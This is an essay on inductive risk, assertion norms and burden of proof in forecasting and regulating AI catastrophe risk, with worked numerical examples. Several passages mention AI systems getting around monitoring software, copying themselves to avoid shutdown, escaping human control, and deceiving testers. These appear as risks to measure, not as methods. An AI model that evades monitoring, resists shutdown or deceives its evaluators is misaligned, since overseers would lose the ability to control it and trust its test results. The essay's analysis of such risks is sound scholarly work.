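Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gave the best-known version of the argument. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely proves one, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists should be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they didn't insist on being surer.

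In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) treat this argument as pragmatic encroachment applied to science, and reject it. They accept that evidence always leaves some doubt, but deny that scientists need social values to handle it. In their view, a statistical test only helps to show whether a pattern in the data is real, and scientists accept a theory after many kinds of evidence have ruled out the alternatives. They also think that disagreements about social values are harder to resolve than disagreements about evidence, so relying on social values would make it harder for scientists to agree. This defence works better for physics than for AI forecasting, because nobody can run most of the experiments that would rule out alternative forecasts.

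Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will give either the doctor or the vet the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because the vet then has to do without an adequate vaccine. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give them both the same probability and let each decide what to do. Forecasts about AI have even more varied users, from people choosing a pension to ministers considering a ban.

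Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that deciding the probability is 3% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 3%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he called the objection one of the weightiest against his view. Jeffrey seems right about credences themselves. A forecaster can be 3% confident of something without having any opinion about how confident she is, just as people can be in a bad mood without noticing. But to report her credence, she must choose a figure or a word for it, and her choice may be wrong.

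The philosopher Isaac Levi gave another reply in 1960. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) explains that Levi thought scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting one is different from acting on it. The rules of scientific inference might set the minimum probability for acceptance, so that a scientist who follows them needs no further value judgement. Audi adds that a scientist could accept that a drug isn't toxic, refuse to support its general use until there are more tests, and still take it if his own life depended on it. The engineer could likewise accept that her system is safe and not release it. This works as long as she keeps her opinion to herself. If she publishes "The system is safe", other people will act on it, and they may not know how much evidence she thought was enough.

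### Choosing what to call the evidence

Reporting only the data doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats different doses of the pollutant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and disagreed about how many rats had liver cancer. Counting too many doubtful slides as cancer would lead to needlessly strict rules, while counting too few would leave people exposed to a dangerous chemical. Douglas thinks the person labelling the slides should consider which mistake is worse.

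Douglas also limits the role of values, which can help settle how much evidence a claim needs but can't replace evidence. For example, a scientist may not ignore a tumour because she dislikes regulation. Credal pragmatists would give values a larger role.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they have to make value judgements for practical reasons. Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, quote an example in which a scientist must report either "medium" or "high" confidence. If her actual confidence falls between the two, she has to pick the word that fits better. Steele thinks the scientist would need to guess which policy each word would lead to, and consider how good or bad the results would be.

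Blessenohl and Sarikaya think an adviser can choose her words without judging policies. In their view, she should say whatever she expects will make the policymaker's credences most accurate. Suppose her credence is 0.75, and she knows that the minister she advises takes "medium" to mean 0.5 and "high" to mean 0.9. She should say "high", because that leaves his credence 0.15 away from hers, while "medium" leaves it 0.25 away. She needs to know how the minister uses these words, but not whether a pause in AI development would be good.

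Blessenohl and Sarikaya also object on democratic grounds to advisers who choose their words for the sake of the policy. A campaigner can try to change a minister's moral views, and the minister is free to disagree. But if an adviser's morals affect what she says about the facts, the minister can escape their influence only by ignoring scientists altogether, which would be reckless. The adviser could admit what she is doing, but Blessenohl and Sarikaya doubt that the minister could then work out what she would otherwise have said. Whether the minister could do so depends on how she adjusted her statements. A minister can undo a single known adjustment, such as a tenfold weighting, but not many small ones that even the adviser has forgotten.

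### From a vague opinion to a published number

Suppose a government asks a forecaster, Lena, for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. She must first define catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, would leave out a permanent loss of control that nearly everyone survives. In this invented example, including that outcome would double her figure, and counting only human extinction would cut it to 0.4%.

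Stakes can properly affect this choice of definition, because which question is worth asking depends partly on what is at stake. A minister planning emergency hospitals needs to know about mass deaths, while one writing rules for self-improving AI also needs to know about loss of control. But Lena shouldn't pick the broadest definition to get the biggest number and then let people think she is talking about extinction. She can avoid this by giving the figures for all three definitions.

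Next she has to decide which models of the future to include. She considers three:

| Model | Weight | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is about as dangerous as earlier technologies | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| AI makes terrible weapons easier to build | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| AI systems escape human control | 10% | 20% | 2% |

Together these give about 2.7%. If she left out the third model as too speculative and divided its weight among the others in proportion to their weights, she would get 0.7%. If she left out the first model instead, she would get 6.5%. Because a mistake could be so harmful, she has good reason to spend a month studying the third model before she drops it. But to raise its weight from 10% to 30%, she would need evidence that the model is more likely to be right, and the harm a mistake could do is not evidence of that.

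Douglas would probably say that it isn't so easy to keep values out of this step. Toxicologists disagree about whether some carcinogens have a dose below which they are harmless, and Douglas thinks they should consider the costs of error when they choose which assumption to use. Lena doesn't have to choose, because she can keep every model and give each a weight. But people can't always tell how uncertain they should be. In one of Douglas's examples, researchers use death certificates to study rare cancers without knowing how often the certificates are wrong. Lena's 10% weight may be no better than a guess, in which case she should show the total for weights of 5% and 20%. If the other two models split the remaining weight in the same ratio as before, those totals are about 1.7% and 4.6%.

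It hardly matters whether Lena rounds 2.7% to 3%, unless some rule takes effect between the two. But if she rounds her 0.4% for extinction to the nearest whole number, she gets zero, which would make even a free precaution look pointless. So the stakes can affect how many decimal places she reports. They shouldn't make her always round up, because the people who pass on her forecast may round it up again. An analyst could turn 2.7% into 3%, a manager could write "up to 5%", and the minister could then warn parliament of a risk "as high as 10%".

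Lena may also feel that 2.7% is far too exact, and that her opinion is really "somewhere between 1% and 10%". If the government insists on one number, she could give the midpoint, 5.5%, or the geometric mean, about 3.2%, which is as many times larger than 1% as it is smaller than 10%. Neither is obviously right, so she should give the minister the range as well as her best single figure. If she would plan for 10% to be cautious, she can say so separately.

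A full disclosure needn't be long. Lena could write that she puts the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050 at about 3%, and that two percentage points of this come from one model, to which she gives a weight of only 10%. She could add that other reasonable weights would give between 2% and 5%, and that she has not adjusted the figure for the consequences of being wrong. A reader who rejects that model can then subtract its two points.

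Rudner could rightly point out that Lena has made further judgements in choosing which weights are "reasonable", but these matter less if the minister would do the same thing at 1.5% as at 2%. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* similarly argues that scientists can achieve Jeffrey's ideal when their choice of method adds little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate what they report. Forecasts of AI catastrophe often meet neither condition. Lena can still get closer to the ideal by showing her working, even if she can't reach it.

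Douglas thinks scientists can't hand these judgements to someone else, because they may be the only people who know where an error could arise. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists realised that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe investigated and found the chance to be infinitesimal. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger, let alone ruled it out. But *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that concern for society counts against asking individual scientists to consider social consequences as they work. Bethe's example conflicts with this less than it seems to, because the physicists considered the consequences when deciding whether to check the danger, but used physics to work out how likely it was.

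### Setting the alarm level of a test

A test for dangerous abilities shows how stakes can affect a decision without affecting a probability. Suppose a company tests whether its AI systems can get around the software that monitors them. Each system gets a score from 0 to 100, and if the score reaches the alarm level, the company spends another month investigating. Suppose that out of 1,000 systems, 100 have the ability and 900 don't. A false alarm costs 1 unit. The company is trying to decide between three alarm levels:

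| Alarm level | Dangerous systems missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 270 | 275 | 370 |
| 60 | 10 | 90 | 140 | 1,090 |
| 80 | 40 | 9 | 209 | 4,009 |

If missing a dangerous system is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best level is 60. If it is 100 times as bad, the best level is 40, even though the company will then investigate 270 harmless systems to avoid missing nine more dangerous ones. Lowering the level from 60 to 40 is worthwhile when a miss is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than 2.7 times as bad, the best level is 80.

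Douglas describes the same kind of choice in hospitals and courts. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms so that they rarely send home someone having a heart attack. Courts let some guilty people go so that they convict fewer innocent ones.

Suppose a system scores 50. It sets off the alarm if the level is 40, but not if it is 60. Of the 1,000 systems, nine dangerous ones and 180 harmless ones score at least 40 but less than 60, so if the company knows only that the score is in this range, the chance that the system is dangerous is 9/189, or about 4.8%. That chance is the same wherever the company sets the alarm. If a miss is *M* times as bad as a false alarm, an investigation is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1 / (1 + *M*). This threshold is about 17% when *M* is 5 and about 1% when *M* is 100, so a 4.8% chance justifies an investigation only in the second case.

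The company would therefore mislead people by announcing that every system that sets off the alarm is dangerous. With the alarm at 40, only 99 of the 369 systems that set it off (about 27%) have the ability. With the alarm at 80, 87% do. The company should publish the score, the error rates and how bad it assumed each kind of error to be. A regulator who thinks a miss is much worse than the company does can then set a different alarm level without rerunning the test, much as Jeffrey's doctor and vet can use the same probability.

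The company also has to count the consequences of errors only once. Graders have to read what each system did and decide whether it got around the monitoring, and some cases will be as doubtful as the slides of rat livers. If the graders call every doubtful case dangerous because a miss would be so bad, and this adds 10 points to each score, an alarm set at 40 will go off when the score should be 30. The company would do better to have one grader treat doubtful cases as dangerous and another treat them as harmless, and report both scores. If both are above the alarm level, the doubtful cases don't affect whether the alarm goes off.

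### Saying only what you know

Much of this debate has been about what scientists should accept, but scientists usually affect other people through what they say. *Assertion, Nonepistemic Values, and Scientific Practice* (2022) proposes moving the debate from accepting a hypothesis to asserting it. To assert something is, roughly, to present it as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theories on which rules are essential to assertion from theories that only describe what speakers do.

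According to a popular rule, made famous by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, you should assert something only if you know it. This would explain why it is fair to ask "How do you know?" of people who never said that they knew, and why it sounds absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is." It would also explain why people with one ticket in a huge lottery shouldn't say flatly that they have lost before they hear the result, although they almost certainly have.

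The rule may be too strict for science. Researchers often defend a theory in a journal knowing that half their colleagues reject it, and nobody accuses them of wrongdoing. Other specialists understand that these researchers are contributing to an argument, but a minister who reads the same claim in a newspaper may not realize this.

Under this rule, if knowledge depends on the stakes, so does what people may assert. Suppose the engineer with a credence of 0.999 is about to show her system to a few colleagues on a computer with no internet connection. She may know that it is safe, and can say so. At a meeting about a public release, the same evidence may no longer be enough for knowledge, so she should say instead that she puts the chance of a catastrophe at about one in a thousand. A purist who accepts the rule can say that if the engineer knows the system is safe in the first case, she also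 knows it in the second, and so may assert it at the meeting. But the purist can still criticise her for leaving out the one-in-a-thousand chance, which her colleagues most need to hear about.

### Flat claims about doom and safety

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task. They say the title isn't hyperbole, but in the book they limit the claim to systems built with something like today's methods and understanding. The claim is also conditional, so it doesn't imply that anyone will build such a system. If someone is 95% confident of the conditional and thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody will build superintelligence by 2050, their probability of extinction from superintelligence built by then is 38%.

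Yudkowsky and Soares may not know that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is true. They can't know it if it is false. Even if it is true, they would need very strong evidence to know it, and they can't point to any earlier superintelligence. Many well-informed people have heard their arguments and disagree, which is another reason to doubt that they know it. These problems don't depend on the stakes, so a purist who thinks people should assert only what they know can object to the title as easily as a defender of encroachment can.

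The stakes could make it harder or easier for scientists and forecasters to justify asserting a claim, depending on what people use it to decide. The campaigner needed far more confidence in his prediction to choose a permanent ban over a pause than to choose a ban over continued building. Even when he is confident enough to act, he can say "This is likely enough that we should stop" instead of making the flat prediction. That is a claim about what to do, and it doesn't require him to know that everyone would otherwise die.

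Flat denials face the same test. Gary Marcus's article *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* dismisses extinction by 2030, but its title gives no date or probability. It is much easier to know that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 than to know that it never will. Yann LeCun's remark that he was not worried "at all" describes his own feelings, which he can know whether or not they are justified.

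If a minister used Marcus's title as a reason to close a programme that monitors dangerous AI, she would save a little money but possibly put everyone's life at risk, so she would need to be almost certain that he was right. Encroachment therefore makes reassurance harder to assert than a warning when the precaution is cheap. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes a similar complaint about a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk. But when the precaution is drastic and permanent, as with the campaigner's ban, the prediction of doom needs more support.

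People on either side could keep their opinions and obey the rule by putting "I believe" before the flat claim. Their titles would be worse, but readers would know they were reading an opinion. Hubinger did something like this when he wrote that he "personally" put the chance of extinction above 10%. He could know that this was his opinion without knowing whether extinction was likely.

"There is a 10% chance" is harder to defend than "My credence is 10%", because it sounds like a claim about what the evidence supports. Lena may not know that the evidence supports 3% and rules out 2%. She is in a better position to say that it supports a figure between 1% and 10%, and better still to say that the chance isn't negligible. Weaker claims are easier for her to know but less useful to a minister who has to choose.

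Hedging can also mislead. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million can truthfully say that AI "could kill everyone", and a company that has done no tests can truthfully say that it has "no evidence" of danger. Under Blessenohl and Sarikaya's rule, these statements are wrong because the speaker can expect them to leave listeners with inaccurate credences. But the rule also seems to require lies in some cases, as Blessenohl and Sarikaya recognise. Suppose Lena's credence is 4% and she knows that the minister always halves whatever forecasters tell him. She would have to lie and say 8% to give him an accurate credence. The rule that people should assert only what they know forbids this lie. Lena would do better to say 4% and tell the minister why he shouldn't halve it, especially as her report may reach someone who takes the figure at face value.

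### A casual remark that reaches a minister

Suppose a researcher called Priya is chatting on a small podcast about computer games. The host asks whether an AI system could ever copy itself onto other computers to avoid being switched off, and she says, "No, they can't do that." She is about 97% confident that this is true of current systems. An official hears the podcast and puts her remark in a briefing, and a minister cancels a plan for dealing with escaped systems.

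If the stakes for everyone who later relies on a remark count, Priya may not have known that what she said was true, and so may have broken the rule without any way of telling. That seems harsh. Grimm suggested counting only people who might actually come to rely on a belief. A minister was not an obvious listener to this podcast, but would be an obvious member of the audience if Priya were giving evidence to parliament or talking on the national news. On this view, public experts have to be more careful than other people even when they are off duty, but they can still sometimes chat about their work.

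Other theories of assertion put more weight on what happens after someone makes a claim. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares two versions of the idea that asserting something commits you to its being so. The version associated with C. S. Peirce explains the commitment as liability, roughly as if the speaker had signed a guarantee. The version associated with Robert Brandom explains it through the rules for giving and asking for reasons, so the speaker has to defend the claim if challenged. Shapiro finds the second more defensible, and it also seems fairer to Priya. She can't compensate people for the damage done by an escaped AI system, but if the official phones her, she can explain why she said what she did, or take it back.

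Priya could take back her claim without admitting that she had been careless, as many of Dinges and Zakkou's participants did when they heard about the urgent bill. She might tell the official that she still thinks she was right, but that there is about a 3% chance she was wrong, and that she was talking only about today's systems.

The official is also at fault. Unlike Priya, he knew what the minister would use the remark for, and he could have asked her how sure she was before he put it in the briefing. By quoting her by name without mentioning the podcast, he made a passing comment look like expert advice. If he can't reach her, he should at least tell the minister where the remark came from and that nobody has checked it.

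## How much evidence should be needed before acting on the risk?

Suppose the evidentialists are right, and a minister who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance should keep that figure however bad the catastrophe would be. She still has to decide what a 1% chance is enough for. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a pause costs 4 and removes a fifth of the risk, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 4 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 2%. Here is the same calculation for some other measures, all with invented numbers:

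| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worthwhile if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research team | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Compulsory safety tests | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| One-year pause | 4 | 20% | 2% |
| Permanent ban | 300 | 90% | 33% |

At 1%, the minister should pay for the research team and the tests but not order the pause. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, every figure in the last column falls to a tenth, and the pause becomes worthwhile too, although her credence is still 1%. (The table compares each measure with doing nothing. With the catastrophe at 1,000 units, the ban is better than the pause only above about 42%.)

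In this example there are four thresholds for acting on AI risk, and the highest is more than 300 times the lowest. People who argue about the burden of proof, meaning which side has to supply evidence and how much, often write as if there were only one.

### A low bar for taking the danger seriously

The philosopher Huw Price hopes the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* will become a slogan as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation". It means that the more damage something could do, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Price mainly criticizes a *Nature* editorial that called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that they distract from the harm AI is already doing and help technology companies attract investment. He objects that some of the field's leading scientists had given these warnings, and that *Nature* could not have had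 the expertise to be as sure as it needed to be that the warnings were wrong, though he doesn't argue that they are correct.

Price compares this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, warned that the cold could make the seals fail. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after a NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management later said it had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

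For AI, Price suggests a stricter comparison. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Price calls this a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could wipe out our species. The limit is hard to apply because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If it applies to each release of a new system, a thousand releases could carry a total risk of one in 10,000. The limit may also be too lax, since a one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, far more than any single flight could justify.

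In the debate about AI, Price puts the heavier burden of proof on people who want to set the concern aside, much as a criminal trial puts it on the prosecution. Price's reason is that wrongly dismissing an existential risk would do so much harm. This is a good argument for listening to the warnings and paying for the cheap measures in the table, but a weaker one for the expensive measures, because the slogan leaves out the cost of precautions.

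In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) tries to justify precautions with as few assumptions as possible. Chappell argues that humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later, and that we should assign at least a 1% chance to this happening within five years. Chappell adds that we can't be confident people would survive it for long, and that they might gradually lose control of the world even if AI improves slowly. Chappell thinks this is enough to justify urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which ones.

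The 1% here is the chance of superintelligence, not of a catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that people wouldn't survive superintelligence would put the chance of catastrophe at only 0.1%. In the table, the research team just breaks even at that probability, which is well below the threshold for a pause.

One commenter on Chappell's post argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1% unless there is strong evidence otherwise, and that whoever makes an extraordinary claim has to supply that evidence. Chappell answered that this decade is unusual, because progress has been startling and a fair number of experts think superintelligence may be close. If someone eventually listed the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence, ours would surely be among them. This seems right, and it makes 1% a modest estimate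 for this decade.

The commenter also objected that plenty of people were already working on AI safety, and that nobody could usefully study a technology that didn't exist yet. This objection doesn't depend on the probability of catastrophe. If the research team in the table removed only 0.01% of the risk instead of 1%, it would be worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe were above 10%. So people who want to spend money on reducing a danger need some evidence that the spending will help, as well as evidence of the danger.

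### How much risk may a company take?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, puts the burden of proof on developers. Imagine you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, but you wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing you, because crossing a street is more dangerous. The limit on acceptable risk must therefore lie somewhere in between. Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show, before deployment, that the risk is small.

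The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter". He has put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his, but thinks the current risk is in double digits and far too high. He also points out that even a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives this calculation a lot of weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

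Häggström warns that a limit like Aaronson's is dangerous if companies apply it to each release separately. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, we would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Aaronson's 2% was for continued AI development as a whole. Divided equally among 35 releases, that is about 0.06% each, so the engineer's system, with its 0.1% chance of catastrophe, would be over the limit. The risks may not be independent, since a run of safe releases is some evidence that the next will be safe. But a company that relies on this has to show that the next system is similar enough to the earlier ones.

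One practical reason to make companies supply the evidence is that they have the system, the staff who built it and the test results, while outsiders have to ask for access. This doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict AI. They think a government has to justify a restriction to the people it will disadvantage, and that a probability can't justify one unless somebody can explain where it came from. An insurer can point to past accidents involving similar drivers, but nothing in the past is much like extinction from AI. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate the chance of one from physics and from thousands of smaller impacts.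 Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it.

The remaining evidence is the forecasters' track records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score. So we can learn almost nothing from a good record on elections about whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

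Estimates varied widely in a forecasting tournament held in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. The two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

Still, a minister can't avoid the question by refusing to use probabilities, because leaving AI companies alone is also a choice. Price notes that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large trials either, and that risk managers often have to make do with experts' rough judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. As one reader replied, if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard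 to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident of that. The reader added that governments should also check that a policy would help if the risk is high.

If the catastrophe in the table is extinction, the tests and the pause are worthwhile at the tournament's 3% figure but not at its 0.38% figure, so those decisions depend on the disagreement. The research team is worthwhile at both figures, and the ban at neither. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against a minister who orders a pause because of a 3% survey estimate, but weak against one who pays for research. Their view of the burden of proof and Price's can both be right, because ignoring the danger altogether and imposing a drastic restriction each require strong evidence.

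### When waiting is dangerous too

Under the precautionary principle, roughly, governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because scientists still disagree about the existential threat from AI, this principle could in theory require governments to regulate AI. Kaivanto (2025) points out in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that interest groups on the other side appeal to an "innovation principle".

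The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of strong versions of the precautionary principle. According to his *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), these versions put the burden of proof on anyone who creates a possible risk, and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The central objection, made in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, is that a principle this strong forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, it would forbid a company to release a new AI system that might cause a catastrophe, but also forbid the company to withhold it, because the system might find a cure for a disease that kills millions.

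Supporters can answer that the principle should apply only to catastrophes. An article in Lawfare defends a "maximin" strategy for AI, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. But if the minister applies this rule to outcomes alone, it can favor the less cautious policy. The worst outcome without a pause is a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 units. With a pause, it is the same catastrophe plus the 4 units lost by pausing, so the rule favors not pausing. The rule works better if she compares expected losses. If the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 10%, the highest expected loss is 100 units without the pause and 84 with it.

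The loss from a pause may also be much greater than 4. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence that went well would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds when *x* is below about 97%. In terms of the reliance threshold, people would lose 40 years if it went badly and gain 1,360 if it went well, so a credence of about 3% that it is safe would be enough.

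The result depends heavily on how much medicine is assumed to improve. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below a third to justify launching. The simple model also compares launching now only with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, waiting is often better, though usually for no more than a few years. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

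Whether a year's delay would save lives depends on how much it would lower the risk. As a rough calculation, about 170,000 people die each day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.78% of everyone alive. Suppose that superintelligence would have saved all of them, and that only people alive today count. If launching now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected share of people who survive is 90%. If a year's delay would lower that chance to 8%, as Ines thinks, the expected share is 0.9922 × 92%, or about 91.3%, so the delay saves lives overall. But if the delay would lower the chance only to 9.5%, the expected share is about 89.8%, and more people would die than if the launch went ahead now.

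In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom counting only people alive now. When Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live, he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years. In the rough calculation above, the same reduction is worth a delay of only a year or so. The difference depends on whose lives matter, which evidence about AI will not settle.

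Häggström also thinks most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for a chance of living to 1,000. If so, a higher life expectancy isn't what they want most. They should also have a say in whether to take the risk. Giving each person a veto would amount to a ban, so he suggests developers should need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That consent would be very hard to arrange. But patients normally decide whether to have risky surgery, and in Bostrom's comparison the patient is all of humanity.

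### Is another test worth paying for?

People deciding about AI can often look for more evidence before they act. Return to the engineer, who has a credence of 0.999 that her system is safe and would gain 1 unit by releasing it if she is right and lose 10,000 if she is wrong. On her present evidence she should hold it back, which gains nothing. Now suppose she can pay 0.2 units for a test that catches 95% of dangerous systems but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. These are the chances of each result:

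| | Passes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8991 | 0.0999 |
| Dangerous | 0.00005 | 0.00095 |

If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 0.1% to 0.00005 / 0.89915, or about 0.006%. That is below her 0.01% threshold, so she can release it. If the test flags the system, the chance rises to only about 0.9%, but that is more than enough reason to hold it back.

Before she knows the result, releasing the system only if it passes has an expected value of 0.8991 − 0.00005 × 10,000, or about 0.4 units. Subtracting what she gives up to run the test leaves about 0.2, which is still above zero, so she should run it. The possible loss is large enough to make the test worth running, but only the result changes her credence.

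If the loss were only 100 units, she should skip the test and release the system, because she would lose more by running the test than it could be expected to save. If the loss were 100,000, the test would be useless, because even a pass would leave too much risk for her to release the system. The test is worth running only when the loss is between about 320 and 14,000 units, and above that range she needs a better test.

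The test helps most at a careless company that would otherwise have released the system untested. That company could expect to lose about 9 units, so the test improves its expected outcome by more than 9. The engineer would otherwise have held the system back, so the test gains her 0.2 units.

All this depends on the test catching 95% of dangerous systems. If it caught only 90%, a pass would no longer justify a release. Häggström doubts that developers can know such a figure, partly because a system may deceive its testers, as Navaie also warned. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the test catches only half of dangerous systems. Then on average it catches 90.5%, and the chance of danger after a pass is just over 0.01%, slightly too high to justify a release. She might do better to spend her money on finding out how good the test is, for example by building systems with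 known dangerous abilities and counting how many it catches.

Developers and scientists often call for more research and then go ahead anyway. Häggström notes that physicists called further work "highly desirable" in their report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The report is dated 1946, a year after the first explosion. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but that fully characterising such risks would take more research. A call for more research is a reason to wait only when the research could change the decision and would do more good than the delay would do harm.

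### Asking for more confidence when the stakes are higher

The engineer's 0.006% may be her best guess even if she has little confidence in it. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, illustrates the difference with two urns of black and white balls. You have drawn a ball from one urn a million times, putting it back each time, and half the draws were black. You know nothing about the mixture in the other. Your credence that the next ball will be black may be 0.5 for both urns, but you can be far more confident in that figure for the urn you have sampled. Under standard decision theory, you should be equally willing to bet on either. Many people prefer to bet on the sampled urn, and Hill thinks this is reasonable.

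Hill proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence you need in a belief before you use it in a decision. In an example from Hill (2013), a governor is sure enough of an estimate that a risk is at most one in 100,000 to rely on it when deciding about a factory, but not when deciding about genetically modified crops, because the consequences could be much graver.

To make this precise, Hill represents a person's opinions as a series of sets of probabilities, each inside the next. The smallest might contain only the person's best guess. The larger the set, the more confident the person can be that it includes the right probability. A "cautiousness coefficient" determines which set to use for a decision, with higher stakes calling for a larger set. One rule is to calculate each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then pick the option whose lowest expected value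 is highest.

Suppose the engineer's system has passed the test. Her best guess is that the test catches 95% of dangerous systems, but she is very confident only that it catches between 80% and 98%. The chance that her system is dangerous is then somewhere between about 0.002% and 0.022%. She has two decisions to make:

| Decision | Gain if safe | Loss if dangerous | Probability she uses | Expected value |
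|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show it to one customer offline | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0056% (best guess) | about +0.0004 |
| Release it to the public | 1 | 10,000 | 0.022% (worst in the range) | about −1.2 |

The loss is 10,000 times the gain in both cases, so the reliance threshold is the same. If she acts on her best guess, she should go ahead with both. Under Hill's proposal, she can go ahead with the demonstration but should hold back the release, because the size of the stakes matters as well as the ratio of loss to gain. Hill's proposal fits the ordinary idea of high stakes better than the measure Russell criticised.

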